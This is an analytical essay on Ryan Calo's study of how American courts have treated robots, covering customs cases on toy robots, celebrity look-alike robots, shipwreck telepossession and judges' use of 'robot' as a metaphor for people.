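# Ryan Calo's "Robots in American Law": what six decades of robot cases show about judges and AI liability

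## How the study was made and what it claims

Ryan Calo's *Robots in American Law* (2016) examines American court decisions involving robots from the mid-twentieth century on. Calo teaches law at the University of Washington, where he co-founded the Tech Policy Lab, a research unit that spans law and computer science. He collected disputes over actual machines, such as imported toys, singing restaurant puppets and a submersible at a shipwreck, as well as opinions in which judges described a person as a robot. Calo thinks these cases show how courts will treat new machines, and this worries him because he concludes that judges hold "poor, increasingly outdated views about robots" that will leave them ill prepared for future disputes.

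Calo posted the paper in February 2016 on SSRN, an online archive where academics share working papers, and revised it in March. On 1 April he presented it in Miami at We Robot, a conference on robotics and law that he had co-founded. The half about metaphor became a separate article, *Robots as Legal Metaphors* (2017), in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*. The other half, a survey of actual robot cases, bears more directly on machines but appears to still be a working paper. Calo cites it in the 2017 article only as a draft in his own files, and the selected publications in his curriculum vitae, which run to 2026, include the metaphor article but not the longer study.

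Calo compares robots with the early internet. Lawyers who began to write about the internet in the 1990s had few decisions to draw on because the technology was so new. In an earlier article, *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015), he recounts how courts had to settle basic matters, such as whether a Californian company could be sued in Pennsylvania because people there could use its website. Robots, by contrast, had been in American life for decades before the current wave of investment, and people had gone to court over them. In a 2009 blog post, *A Short Tour Of Robot Case Law*, Calo had already listed eight such disputes, including one about a man who fired four shotgun blasts at a police robot. In his conference summary, *Ryan Calo on ‘Robots In American Law’* (University of Miami School of Law), he wrote that the project tends to refute the view that lawyers have no idea how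 the law will react to robots.

He also wanted to test existing theories, including his own, against the record. In the 2015 article he had argued that three qualities set robots apart from the internet. Robots have bodies, so faulty software can break bones as well as lose data. They increasingly do things that nobody planned. And people respond to them socially; soldiers have sometimes put themselves in danger to save a military robot. Old cases offer some evidence about bodies and social response but, as Calo admits, almost none about unplanned behaviour. He said in Popular Science's *The Secret History Of American Robot Law* that courts had "grappled with every other thing" but not with unplanned behaviour.

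### What counts as a robot

Calo uses a definition from computer science, in which a robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, processes what it senses and acts on the world. A laptop with a camera is not a robot because it senses and processes but does not act on the world. A remote-control car with a camera is not one either, because a person does the processing.

Each ability comes in degrees. NASA staff largely control a Mars rover from Earth, for example, but the rover will not necessarily carry out a command that would drive it over a cliff.

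"Acting" is the hard part of the definition because even a screen changes the world in some sense. A film can move an audience, and flashing lights can set off a seizure. Under Calo's working rule, a machine acts if it changes its environment directly, and supplying information in a readable form is not enough. In the fullest sense, a robot is therefore a physical object that can exert force. Calo allows for borderline cases, though, such as an imagined room with a projected human figure, sensors, speakers and a line of credit that lets the controlling program order takeaway food. He thinks it would be somewhat arbitrary to deny that this system acts.

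By this standard, many of the machines in the old cases barely count as robots. A wind-up toy senses nothing, the restaurant puppets ran through a fixed routine, and human operators steered the shipwreck submersible from a distance. Calo allows for this by describing his material as cases about "robots or close analogs". Still, when judges in these cases wrote about robots, they were mostly dealing with simpler machines.

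Calo finds that judges in unrelated areas of law describe a robot in much the same way, as a machine that may look like a person but cannot depart from its instructions. He contrasts this programmed-machine view with *emergent behaviour*, meaning useful or harmful conduct that a system's makers and operators did not anticipate. He borrowed the term from Steven Johnson's 2001 book *Emergence*. The usual illustration is an ant colony, in which each ant follows simple rules and the colony as a whole does complicated things. Calo avoids the more common word "autonomy" because it suggests that the machine means to do what it does, and he sees no such intention in present robots.

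Calo's everyday example of emergent behaviour is an Amazon warehouse where software places goods according to what customers tend to buy together. The first Harry Potter book might end up beside children's toothpaste, and no employee necessarily knows where a given item is. His examples of harm include the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs that were largely harmless on their own together destabilised the stock market. Emergent behaviour has to be, in Calo's words, "genuinely surprising", so randomness alone does not qualify. If a program multiplies every input by a random number, nobody can predict the exact answer, but it will always be a number, as everyone expects.

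Calo grants that all robots run on software, and he adds in a footnote that even the surprising ones will "behave as programmed". They differ in whether anyone could have predicted what the programming would lead to. A judge who writes that a robot only follows its program is therefore right about the machine, but would be wrong to assume that somebody must have chosen or foreseen the result.

### How hundreds of cases became nine

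Calo and a small team of research assistants went through state and federal decisions from about six decades. Accounts differ on the number of cases. Calo's article for Slate mentions hundreds, and Robohub's review of the paper, *American law needs a reboot when it comes to robots* (2016), says over 200. Vice's *Legal Analysis Finds Judges Have No Idea What Robots Are* reports thousands, found by searching for "robot" and similar terms such as "artificial intelligence". The larger figure may count every search result, and the smaller one only the cases the team examined. The disputes came from criminal, maritime, immigration, import and tax law, among other fields.

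Calo set aside many of the cases because the robot was incidental, meaning the case would probably have come out the same way with some other object in its place. His example is *Nannuzzi v. King* (1987), in which a robotic lawnmower malfunctioned and injured a cameraman on the set of *Maximum Overdrive*, Stephen King's film about machines that come alive and attack people. Calo points out that a falling stage light would have raised basically the same legal issue.

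That left a much smaller group. Strauss Center's *Robots in American Law* (2016), an account of a talk Calo gave in Texas in March 2016, mentions some cases from the 1940s and 1950s and "dozens" from later decades in which the robot mattered to the dispute. Calo built nine case studies from these and the metaphor cases, and divided them into two groups. The first covers robots as objects of law, meaning machines that people went to court about. The second covers robots as figures in judges' reasoning, in cases that involved no robot but where the judge mentioned one to make a point about a person.

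Robohub counts six studies of actual robots, which leaves three of robots as a metaphor. The subjects Calo raised in his talks and interviews fit that division. Six involve actual robots: the tariff on toy robots, robot look-alikes of celebrities, a tax on performances, rights over a shipwreck, a mid-air collision with a plane on autopilot, and burglary by machine. The other three use the robot as a metaphor: the judge who must not be a robot, the witness who sounds like one, and the person who acts as somebody else's robot.

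### The two main claims

Calo's first claim is that robots blur the line between a person and an instrument. Courts have had to ask whether a robot can represent a person, imitate one, extend a person's reach or absolve a person of blame (summarised in Dent-Spargo, 2016, *Robots in US Law*). Their answers vary with the context. Calo does not find the difficulty surprising, and cites research by the psychologist Peter Kahn and colleagues, who found that people in general struggle to class robots as either objects or living things and proposed a separate category in between.

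The cases partly support this claim. Judges had to answer such questions, and some wrote at length about what a robot is. But some of the difficulty came from the statutes. If Congress taxes dolls and other toys at different rates, importers will litigate over any toy that is hard to classify, whether or not it is a robot.

The second claim is that judges have a poor and increasingly outdated idea of what robots are. Calo varies the strength of this claim. In the abstract of the 2016 paper, he says that faulty notions about robots lead judges to "questionable or contradictory results", which is a criticism of decisions already made. In the conference summary, he says that if the programmed-machine view was ever true, it no longer is. In the later Harvard article, he calls the same view a "relatively accurate" description of the robots that judges had seen so far and says the danger lies in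 future cases. This last version is the easiest to defend, but it is a forecast about machines that behave in surprising ways, and past cases about predictable machines can't confirm it.

The two claims are also hard to reconcile, because if judges share one picture of the robot and still reach conflicting results, the picture cannot have decided those results by itself. Calo partly concedes this. Robohub quotes him as accepting that a judge may talk about robots in one way and decide robot cases in another. He still thinks it reasonable to expect that how judges talk about robots has some effect on how they decide, because they so often reason about new technology by analogy.

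### What the search leaves out

For the metaphor article, Calo reports searching Westlaw, a commercial database of court decisions, for headnotes containing "robot" or words derived from it. A headnote is an editor's short summary of a point of law that appears above the published opinion. Calo then removed every case with a real robot in it. He calls headnotes "an imperfect heuristic" because lawyers, not judges, write them after the decision. He defends using them on the grounds that they are meant to capture the core of a court's reasoning and that later courts often cite their language.

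That is a sensible place to start, but if a judge compared a witness to a robot and the editor left the comparison out, the search would not find the opinion. It would also miss opinions that referred only to puppets or automata.

The word "robot" is a bigger problem, because English speakers who call a person a robot already mean someone who acts without a will of their own. The Funk & Wagnalls definition, which Robohub quotes from one of the cases, includes "one who works mechanically and heartlessly". A search for people whom judges called robots will mostly find that sense of the word. So some of the uniformity that Calo noticed reflects English usage and would exist even if every judge were trained in engineering.

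For cases involving actual robots, the doubtful step is removing the incidental ones. *Nannuzzi* was an injury claim, as was *Payne v. ABB Flexible Automation* (1997), which Calo had put on his 2009 list. In *Payne*, workers risked being caught in an industrial robot's jaws, and the court held that the robot's manufacturer was not liable because the worksite was not properly secured. Lawsuits like these resemble a future robot accident much more than a dispute about toy tariffs does. Yet the test for incidental cases tends to exclude them because ordinary law could deal with them. A count of how often robots confuse judges would have to include them.

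According to Vice, the nine case studies are ones in which the judge's decision was "particularly confounding or interesting". If so, the sample cannot show that confusion is typical, though choosing such cases is a reasonable way to show what kinds of question robots raise. Nine case studies over six decades, most involving a different legal rule, are also few to generalise from. A search of decisions will usually miss disputes settled out of court, because most leave no judicial opinion.

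The sorting also rests on one scholar's judgement of when a robot "really mattered". Another reader might sort the cases differently, and Calo himself kept adding cases. In a 2018 lecture, *Keynote Address*, he described one that a research assistant had found the year before, in which a car-parts manufacturer and a consultant were in a dispute over the quality of some factory robots. One side wanted to keep the jury from hearing that the robots had almost torn a man's head off and that they were "obviously tired". Calo's claim is about judges, and this language apparently came from the parties or their witnesses, but it suggests that someone in the dispute did not think of the robots as machines that only do what they are told.

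## Cases about actual robots: toys, puppets, look-alikes and a shipwreck

### Toy robots at customs

In the 1950s American customs officials normally charged a duty of 50% of the value of a toy with a spring mechanism, but 35% if it was a metal figure of an "animate object". Louis Marx & Company and another importer brought in a wind-up toy invoiced as a "Mechanical Walking Robot". It had a flimsy wire coil on top, a painted meter and clock on the front, and a metal hook or claw on each side. The officials charged 50%, and the importers asked the customs court for the lower rate.

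In *Marx v. United States* (1958), the court had to decide whether a toy robot depicted something animate. The importers' lawyer argued that it did, because a robot is a "synthetic man" and a toy robot therefore imitates a living thing. Chief Judge Oliver rejected this argument. He found nothing in the Webster's and Funk & Wagnalls definitions of "robot" to suggest that a robot has life, and concluded that a robot is "a mere automaton". The toy therefore did not depict anything animate, and the importers owed a 50% duty.

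The only witness, the importing company's traffic manager, identified a sample of the toy and gave no evidence about robots. The court therefore took its idea of a robot from dictionaries, one of which allowed for a device that works "with what appears to be almost human intelligence". Oliver quoted that definition, but it made no difference because "animate" meant having animal life. In an earlier case about Dinky Toys, the same court had classed trees as inanimate, along with benches and fences. Even a robot that behaved unpredictably would have been inanimate. The phrase "mere automaton" fits the view of robots as programmed machines, but the result did not depend on it.

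Calo's account of the case in Slate differs slightly from the opinion and makes the court sound more puzzled about robots than it was. He writes that the court distinguished a robot, "which represents a human", from the toy, "which only represents a robot". The second half matches the opinion, but the first half was the importers' argument, which their lawyer made when answering questions from the bench. Oliver rejected that argument and relied on the simpler point that robots are not alive. Calo also says that an animate object would be a doll, but the opinion's category was wider and covered figures of animals as well as people.

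The same court heard a harder case in 1971, when the rates in dispute were 35% and 21%. The Lewis Galoob Company had imported an 11-inch, battery-operated "Swivel-O-Matic astronaut" from Japan, with a painted human face inside its head. It slid forward on rubber wheels, its body spun all the way around, its chest lit up and opened, and two guns popped out and fired. An astronaut is a living being, so the importer had an argument for the lower rate that Marx had lacked.

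In *Lewis Galoob Co. v. United States* (1971), Judge Maletz tested that argument against the sample. No astronaut can swivel 360 degrees at the waist or shoot guns from a chest cavity, and the head's position ruled out a human body inside the figure. Maletz held that a painted face could not make a figure animate when the rest of it could not represent any living being. He quoted Oliver's description of a robot and said it applied equally here, but he used a different method, asking whether the figure as a whole could be a person. Under that approach, a toy that looked convincingly like a man in a spacesuit might have qualified for the lower rate, even if it was mechanical inside.

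### Puppets that do not perform

In 1987, a Maryland court considered whether a machine can perform, in *Comptroller of the Treasury v. Family Entertainment Centers*. The state taxed food sold at a place "where there is furnished a performance". Chuck E. Cheese restaurants had life-size animatronic puppets that danced and sang for the diners, and the state's tax authority argued that this was a performance.

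The court ruled for the restaurants. Calo recounts in Slate that the judges wrote at length about the meaning of "performance" and why a robot lacks the necessary spontaneity. They reasoned that performing music takes skill, and that even a skilled human may make a mistake. In their view, a pre-programmed robot has no such skill and cannot make a spontaneous human mistake. Like a wind-up toy, it can carry out a task but cannot perform a piece of music.

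The court needed some way to separate live entertainment from the playing of a recording. The possibility of mistakes is a plausible test, if an odd-seeming one, because a live show can differ from one night to the next. By that standard, the puppets' show was closer to a recording than to live entertainment.

The view of robots as programmed machines mattered more in this case than in any other case about actual robots in this section. Calo objects that courts seem to assume a machine cannot behave spontaneously because it runs on a program. The objection is sound in general, but it does not show the Maryland court decided wrongly, because these puppets repeated a fixed routine.

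The judges' reasoning would be harder to apply to a robot that improvises. A machine that makes up a new solo every night might give a performance if performing requires only spontaneity, but no machine could if it requires *human* spontaneity. The judges didn't distinguish between the two, and with these puppets they had no reason to. A later court that quoted their reasoning without noticing the difference could make the mistake Calo fears.

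### Robots that look like celebrities

Vanna White turned the letters on the game show *Wheel of Fortune*. Samsung ran a print advertisement showing a robot in a blonde wig, gown and jewellery next to a game board like the one on the show. White sued, partly under the right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their identity.

In 1992 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, allowed *White v. Samsung* to go forward. Calo writes in Slate that the majority thought the robot "represented" White. She lost her claim under California's statute against using a person's "likeness", because the judges agreed that a robot with mechanical features was not her likeness. But she succeeded under the state's judge-made law, which the majority read as protecting a person's identity more broadly. The wig, gown, pose and game board together left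 little doubt that Samsung meant her.

One judge on the panel, Arthur Alarcón, disagreed. Comparing White with the machine, he wrote, "The other is a robot. No one could reasonably confuse the two." That is surely true, but the majority's argument did not depend on confusion, because people could recognise White in the robot without mistaking it for her, just as they recognise a politician in a cartoon.

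Judge Alex Kozinski had a different objection when the full court declined to rehear the case in 1993. He thought the majority had given celebrities a right over anything that reminds the public of them, and that this would leave too little room for parody and later creative work. His objection concerned how far intellectual property should extend, and it would have applied equally to a cartoon of White.

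The same court soon heard another robot case, *Wendt v. Host International*. The actors who played Norm and Cliff on the television comedy *Cheers* had sued over animatronic figures of those characters in airport bars. The company that ran the bars had a licence from Paramount, which owned the show's copyright. In 1997 a panel held that a jury should decide whether the figures resembled the actors closely enough. As before, the full court refused to rehear the case and Kozinski dissented. He began with the words "Robots again", which Calo used to open his summary for the University of Miami School of Law. This time Kozinski objected that the actors' publicity rights interfered with the copyright owner's right to use its own characters.

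Calo counts *White* as a case in which the robot mattered. It mattered to the statutory claim, because the majority contrasted the robot with a mannequin moulded to White's exact features. But the broader ruling, which let her right-of-publicity claim proceed, would probably have been the same with a plain shop dummy in the same wig and gown. Calo set other cases aside as incidental for similar reasons.

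### Do the decisions contradict each other?

Atlas Obscura sums up part of Calo's study by saying that robots can't give performances and aren't animate objects, but can take possession of things for their operators. In the celebrity cases, a robot could also represent Vanna White or Norm from *Cheers*.

Most of the strangeness in these rulings comes from the judges answering different legal questions. The customs judges asked whether a toy depicted a living kind of thing, while the judges in the celebrity cases asked whether a company had traded on a particular person's fame. The same object can get a "no" to the first question and a "yes" to the second. If somebody had imported the Swivel-O-Matic in a blonde wig and an evening gown, with a small game board, the guns in its chest would still have made it subject to the higher duty, but White could also have sued over it.

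The judges did differ in how they treated resemblance. Maletz gave a human face almost no weight because the rest of the figure was impossible for a human, while the *White* majority gave a wig and a gown a great deal of weight although the body was plainly a machine. The laws' different purposes explain this, since a customs officer has to put the whole object into one category, but an advertiser can exploit a celebrity with a few well-chosen details. The disagreement within the *White* court is better evidence for Calo because the judges were considering the same robot under the same law, and Alarcón thought its being a robot was decisive. That evidence is still limited, because Alarcón was only one judge and was outvoted.

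### Possession of a shipwreck by robot

In Calo's other group of cases, the robot extends what a person can do. One example, according to the Strauss Center, concerns whether a thief who uses a machine has made the physical entry that burglary requires. The best-known case involves a shipwreck.

The *S.S. Central America* sank in a hurricane on 12 September 1857 with about 425 people and a large cargo of gold from the California gold rush. The wreck lies about 8,000 feet down, 160 miles off South Carolina. Judge Russell (1992), in *Columbus-America Discovery Group v. Atlantic Mutual Insurance Company*, describes how a company called Columbus-America set out to recover it. In 1987 the company believed it had found the ship and obtained a court order to keep rivals out of the area. It spent two years on the site and brought up several artefacts and many lumps of coal before it realised it was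 the wrong ship. It then found the right one, and in August 1989 the court gave it exclusive control of the new area.

Under the law of salvage, someone who recovers property from the sea, called a salvor, earns a reward, but the property still belongs to its owner. Possession mattered because the first salvor to take possession of a wreck can keep others away while the work continues and has a fair prospect of success. Without that protection, a rival could let someone else pay for years of searching and then recover the gold. Salvors usually took possession by sending divers to the wreck or raising it, but neither was practical at 8,000 feet. Spencer (2012), in *Broadcasting Video Online from 5000 Feet Underwater*, puts the limit for archaeological work with ordinary diving gear at about 150 feet.

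In 1989 the federal trial court in Norfolk, Virginia, therefore accepted what it called telepossession, meaning possession through a remotely operated robot. The court looked for four things:

1. The salvor has located the object.
2. The salvor has live images of it.
3. The salvor has placed robotic manipulators on or near the object, or is able to, and people on the surface can direct them.
4. The salvor intends, at present, to control where the object lies, which can include deliberately leaving it undisturbed.

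Accounts of the case describe the machine differently. Calo writes in Slate of "unmanned submarines", the Strauss Center of a robotic submarine, and Russell of a "submersible robot" that could pick up anything from a small gold coin to an anchor weighing thousands of pounds. These phrases don't establish who was in control, but the third element does, because it refers to people directing the manipulators from the surface. That fits Spencer's description of underwater vehicles of this type, which are "not capable of autonomous activity" and which a pilot on the ship steers through a cable while watching live video.

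The court held that a company can possess a wreck by means of a robot, not that a robot can itself possess anything. The judge saw the robot as an instrument under human direction, which was accurate for this machine and helped him adapt an old rule sensibly. The case therefore counts against any broad claim that judges go wrong when they view robots as programmed machines.

Telepossession also did not make Columbus-America the owner of the gold. The trial court did award the company all of it after a ten-day trial in 1990. Insurers who paid claims on the lost cargo in the 1850s had acquired the owners' rights, but the trial judge found that they had since abandoned them. Russell and a majority of the appeals court found too little evidence of abandonment and reversed the award in 1992. As Spencer reports, the trial court then gave the company 90% of the value of the recovered items as a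 salvage reward, and the appeals court upheld that in 1995. The company and the insurers later settled. In 2014, as *Recovery Ltd. Partnership v. The Wrecked & Abandoned Vessel* records, the court gave exclusive rights over the site to a different company by naming it the salvor in possession.

### What the *Titanic* rulings add

Calo says in Slate that telepossession "survives to this day". The litigation over the *Titanic*, in the same Virginia court, gives this only limited support. In *RMS Titanic, Inc. v. Wrecked & Abandoned Vessel*, Judge Clarke (1998) wrote that the wreck lay two and a half miles down and that reaching it required a *manned* submersible. The salvage company also planned to use remotely operated vehicles, but its rights did not depend on them. The court had confirmed those rights in 1996 because the company had worked diligently, planned to continue and was likely to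 succeed.

Clarke did cite a 1990 decision about the *Central America*, but on how a court gets authority over a wreck that nobody can bring into its district. The court can act if someone brings in a piece of the wreck. The *Titanic* company had presented a wine decanter, and the court treated this as enough to protect the salvage work at the site.

The *Titanic* rulings are more useful on the limits of possession. Clarke barred a tour operator and its customers from visiting and photographing the wreck, but the appeals court reversed that part of his order in 1999. The company also asked to own the artefacts outright, which the trial court refused because a salvor works on behalf of the owner. The Fourth Circuit upheld the refusal in *R.M.S. Titanic, Inc. v. Wrecked & Abandoned Vessel* (2006). *Titanic Jurisprudence* (2012) quotes a later ruling that a salvor gets a lien, which is a claim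 for payment secured on the property, rather than title to it.

### A submarine that plans its own search

Suppose a company releases a submarine with no cable or pilot. The submarine chooses where to search, finds a wreck that nobody expected in that area, and picks up a plate. A rival ship arrives the next morning. Does the company possess the wreck?

The company can probably satisfy the first element. It built or hired the submarine and sent it to look for wrecks, so a court would have little reason to deny that the company had located this one. The parties might dispute when that happened, though, if the submarine recorded the wreck on Monday and nobody on the ship learned of it until Thursday. Columbus-America's two years on the wrong ship also show why a promising sonar target shouldn't be treated as a discovery.

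A submarine without a cable would struggle to send live images, because radio hardly travels through seawater and sound carries far too little data for good live video. It would normally bring its pictures back later, and so fail the second element regardless of how intelligent it was. A simple camera on a timer would fail in the same way.

Self-direction itself matters to the third element. The submarine has a manipulator at the wreck, but no human on the surface is directing it, so the test, read literally, is not met. The company's best reply is that the element also covers the *ability* to place human-directed manipulators. If it has an ordinary tethered robot on board, it can send that down as soon as it hears of the find. The self-directed submarine would then count as a search tool, and possession would begin when people were ready to take over.

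The company can announce in advance that it intends to control any wreck its submarine finds. But the test requires a *present* intent to control the location of a particular object, and nobody at the company knows this wreck exists until the submarine reports back. A judge could accept the general intention as enough or, reading the test more strictly, could hold that the company had no intent about this wreck before Thursday. In that case, a rival who arrived on Wednesday could have the better claim.

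The wording of the telepossession test fits this submarine badly because a court wrote it for a machine with a human pilot. The company would more easily satisfy the factors in the *Titanic* rulings. Diligence, continuing work and a fair prospect of success do not depend on who steers, and the plate could serve the same purpose as the wine decanter. A court could also consider the purpose of possession, as the Norfolk court did in 1989. If the purpose is to protect those who pay for a difficult search from latecomers, the case for protecting the company is just as strong when the submarine chooses its own route.

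## When judges call people robots

In Calo's second group of cases, a judge uses the word "robot" to explain a decision about a person, or sometimes a company, rather than a machine. Calo sees this as the reverse of the usual problem in technology law, where lawyers argue about what a new device resembles. The US Department of Justice, for example, has compared email to a postcard, which anyone on the delivery route can read, because police could then read email more freely than a sealed letter. In the cases below, the judge compares a person to a device that is already familiar, at least as an idea.

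Calo finds that judges who compare people to robots assume that robots are programmed machines. They use "robot" to mean a person without will or discretion, whether that person is a judge, a witness or someone acting under another's control.

### Judges who are not robots

In *Allen v. State*, a man appealing against his murder conviction argued that the trial judge's facial expressions showed bias and turned the jury against him. The Supreme Court of Alabama rejected this argument in 1973, writing that a trial judge is "a human being, not an automaton or a robot". A judge need not be a "Great Stone Face" and may smile at amusing testimony or frown at something shocking (vLex, *Allen v. State*, 1973). The court hoped that Alabama would never put a "stone-cold computer" in a black robe and plug it in behind the bench.

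The robot in *Allen* lacks feeling. A Connecticut opinion that Calo cites likewise mentions an "unfeeling robot". In other opinions, the robot lacks discretion. One federal appeals court held that a sentencing judge need not "robotically recite" every factor in the statute. Another wrote in *Barrow v. Falck* (1993) that a higher court's order does not turn a trial judge into a robot who must carry it out even after new facts or a change in the law make it inappropriate.

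Calo's claim that judges are almost always making the same point when they call people robots is a little too simple, because feeling and discretion are different things. A clerk, for example, might feel a great deal while following an order exactly.

The best-known judge in this group, Judge Higginbotham, used the word "robots" when defending his own impartiality. In *Pennsylvania v. Local Union 542* (1974), twelve black workers accused a mostly white labour union of racial discrimination. The union asked Higginbotham to step aside because he was black and had recently given a talk to a group of black historians. It said the talk had shown his "emotional attachment" to the advancement of black civil rights. Higginbotham refused. He pointed out that nobody expected white judges to give up their heritage or outside interests to be impartial, but the union's request implied that black judges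 had to be "robots who are totally isolated from their racial heritage".

Calo finds two arguments here. The first is that applying a standard to judges of only one race is unequal treatment. Calo accepts that Higginbotham could have said this without mentioning robots. The second is that nobody should want a machine as a judge, because wisdom and mercy come from human experience. The equality argument seems enough to decide the request. The word "robot" makes it more vivid, but it is hard to believe that Higginbotham would have stepped aside if he had not thought of the word.

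### Witnesses who sound like robots

A witness who seems robotic may be found not credible. In *Rong Lin v. Mukasey* (2008), an immigration case, the witness seemed to be "robotically repeating a script rather than testifying from actual experience". In *Kun Ling Chen v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2006), the witness testified well enough at first but appeared "robotic" when pressed for details on cross-examination. Such impressions matter a great deal for people seeking asylum, because they often have few documents that a court can verify.

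A story that sounds memorised can reasonably raise suspicion, but Calo points out that a witness may sound stiff for other reasons, such as speaking through an interpreter or not knowing how people are expected to behave in an American court. A true story may also sound flat because the witness has already told it many times.

Calo found almost no cases outside immigration in which a court discounted testimony for being robotic, and none in which anyone attacked an expert witness on that ground. He takes this as a reason for concern about how judges see immigrants, but he also suggests that one immigration court may have come up with the phrase and later ones may have repeated it. His search results are consistent with both explanations. To distinguish between them, someone would have to compare similar testimony from native and foreign speakers and see which speakers the judges called robotic.

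### The learner driver

Calo returns most often to *Frye v. Baskin* (1950). According to Motherboard, Vice's technology site, Grant Frye bought a new jeep in 1947 and told his 17-year-old son John to let nobody else drive it. John offered to teach a girl named Kathryn Baskin to drive, which she had never done. He showed her the clutch, gears and brakes, then sat beside her and gave directions. Partway through a fast right turn, he told her to go left instead. She jerked the wheel and the jeep flipped into a ditch. Grant sued her for the $200 of damage.

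The suit began in a magistrate's court in Cape Girardeau County, Missouri, where Kathryn was allowed to bring her own claim against John. Vandeventer, the presiding judge on appeal, records that the verdict there was against the father, with no verdict on the claim against John. Motherboard therefore overstates the outcome, at least for the magistrate's court, when it says a lower court held John responsible.

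The appeal court was reviewing a jury's verdict that Kathryn did not have to pay Frye. Juries do not normally explain their verdicts, and the robot comparison came from the appeal judges. Popular Science credits the jury with it, remarking that American juries by then knew enough about robots to decide a traffic case on the idea.

The appeal court could overturn the verdict only if it found Kathryn negligent as a matter of law, meaning that the evidence left a reasonable jury no other choice. It declined to, and said it "need not decide" whether the evidence showed any negligence on her part. The judges wrote that any negligence was John's, because in relation to John she had controlled the jeep as if she were "a robot or an automaton". She turned when he said "turn", and he might as well have had "a longer arm" to steer with from the passenger side.

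The court upheld a verdict that the evidence permitted, and its remark about John was conditional. Calo reads more into the decision than this. In Slate's *What the history of robotics law says about its future* (2016), he writes that the court found no fault in the young woman, and in the Harvard article he says it transferred liability entirely to her date.

Calo also argues that ordinary negligence law would have made Kathryn liable, and that the court could easily have divided the blame between the two teenagers. He suggests comparative negligence, which splits the damages according to each person's share of the fault. But the Missouri decision he cites for it dates from 1983, so the judges of 1950 could not have relied on it. Alternatively, he suggests holding both teenagers liable. That would have required a finding that Kathryn was negligent, but the jury had found for her.

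Calo's most interesting inference is about gender. The court described Kathryn as "completely under the control, tutelage, and domination" of John, and Calo doubts that a judge at the time would have written this about a young man whose female date was teaching him to drive. He is probably right, since "domination" is a strong word for a driving lesson. But he relies on a single judicial opinion and does not compare it with cases about boys who crashed while learning. The facts also partly explain the result, since Kathryn had never driven before and John changed his mind in the middle of a turn.

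The case also fits the programmed-machine view less well than it first appears. Kathryn did as John told her, and this led to a crash that neither of them wanted. The judges were willing to blame John for careless directions without supposing that he meant to wreck his father's jeep. So even a judge who thinks a robot only follows orders can accept that those orders may have unexpected results.

### Companies under someone else's control

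Calo told Popular Science that *Frye* was the first case in which a court treated one person as another's robot and excused her for that reason, and that this had happened "many many many times since". Several of the later examples in his article concern companies. One is *Janvey v. Democratic Senatorial Campaign Committee* (2013), which involved companies that one man had used to run a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with money from later ones. The federal appeals court saw the companies as his "robotic" tools. By Calo's account, they could not be said to have known about the fraud while he controlled them. Once he no longer did, they became separate legal persons again and could sue.

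The word "robot" helped Kathryn Baskin avoid paying for a jeep, but it did more for these companies because it helped them bring claims of their own. It also described them more accurately. A company has no mind apart from the people who run it, so a company under one man's complete control has no will of its own. Baskin did have a will of her own, and she could have stopped the jeep and got out.

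Calling a company a robot can also create liability. Courts sometimes let a claimant reach the personal assets of the person behind a company, but only if that person controlled it completely. In *Culbreth v. Amosa* (1990), the court required the company to have acted "robot-like", in "mechanical response" to pressure on its buttons. The test is hard to meet, so most owners keep their protection.

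The same high standard appears in *Molko v. Holy Spirit Association* (1988), in which former members of the Unification Church said it had brainwashed them. California's Supreme Court let their fraud claim proceed. The majority did not mention robots, but a judge who partly dissented objected that the church had not turned the members into "mindless puppets or robot-like creatures".

In the abstract of the 2016 paper, Calo writes that people who *commit crimes* under another's robotic control might avoid punishment. He repeats the claim in the Harvard article, citing *Frye*, a civil suit over a damaged jeep. *Janvey*, *Culbreth* and *Molko* were also civil cases, so they are weak evidence about how a criminal court would treat someone who claimed to have been a robot.

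### Why the word is useful, and whom it can demean

Calo argues that the word "robot" appeals to judges because people think of a robot as both person and machine. A judge can therefore say that Kathryn was driving the jeep and yet was not responsible for the crash. Calo calls the word "polysemous", a term he borrows from the rhetoric scholar Leah Ceccarelli for words with several simultaneous meanings.

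Calo also draws on James Boyd White, a scholar of law and literature who describes judging as a kind of translation. For White, a good opinion applies the rules correctly and also explains the result in terms that the losing party and the public can follow. Calo thinks the robot metaphor can make the law fairer by helping judges do this, since most people know what a robot is but have never heard of imputed knowledge or negligence as a matter of law.

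Calo worries, though, about whom judges call robots. They have used the label to deny that a young woman controlled her own actions and to dismiss immigrants' sworn statements. Calo calls the comparison of an immigrant to a robot "straightforwardly dehumanizing", and some workers seem to take it that way. In a 2016 complaint against Bristol-Myers Squibb, an employee cited a manager's remark about "working like a robot" as evidence of discrimination against immigrants.

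Calo concedes that the metaphor is not inherently sexist or racist. The Ponzi-scheme cases have nothing to do with anyone's sex or origin, and Higginbotham used the word against people who wanted to hold black judges to a special standard. Of the two worrying examples, the immigration cases seem more serious, even though the language in *Frye* is more striking. Kathryn won her case, so any insult came with a benefit, while an asylum seeker whom a judge finds robotic may lose the case and face deportation.

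### From metaphor to decision

Calo's warning about future robot cases depends on a connection between how judges use the word "robot" about people and how they will decide cases about machines. He starts from research on metaphor, particularly an experiment about crime.

In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city, but the crime figures were identical. The researchers then asked what Addison should do. According to Calo, 74% of the answers in the beast group favoured more enforcement and 26% favoured social reform, compared with 56% and 44% in the virus group. Asked which part of the report had influenced them most, the students generally pointed to the statistics and ignored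 the metaphor.

The effect also appeared when the researchers changed only one word, "beast" or "virus". It disappeared when participants gave a synonym for one of those words and then read a report without the metaphor. It also disappeared when the metaphor came in the last sentence and participants had to choose which issue to investigate. The researchers concluded that a metaphor works by shaping how people take in the information that follows it.

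Other researchers have had trouble finding the effect. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, added a neutral version that called crime a "problem". They ran four experiments, one in the Netherlands and three in the United States, and made the last one large enough to detect a small effect, but they found none. Reading about crime made people more favourable to enforcement whichever word the text used.

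The original pair reported in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013) that the effect persisted when people chose from a list of policies. In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015), they found that public opinion on crime had shifted overall but that the metaphors still made a difference. The effect may well be real, but it seems to depend on the wording and the population, and the 18-point gap in the first experiment doesn't reliably indicate its usual size.

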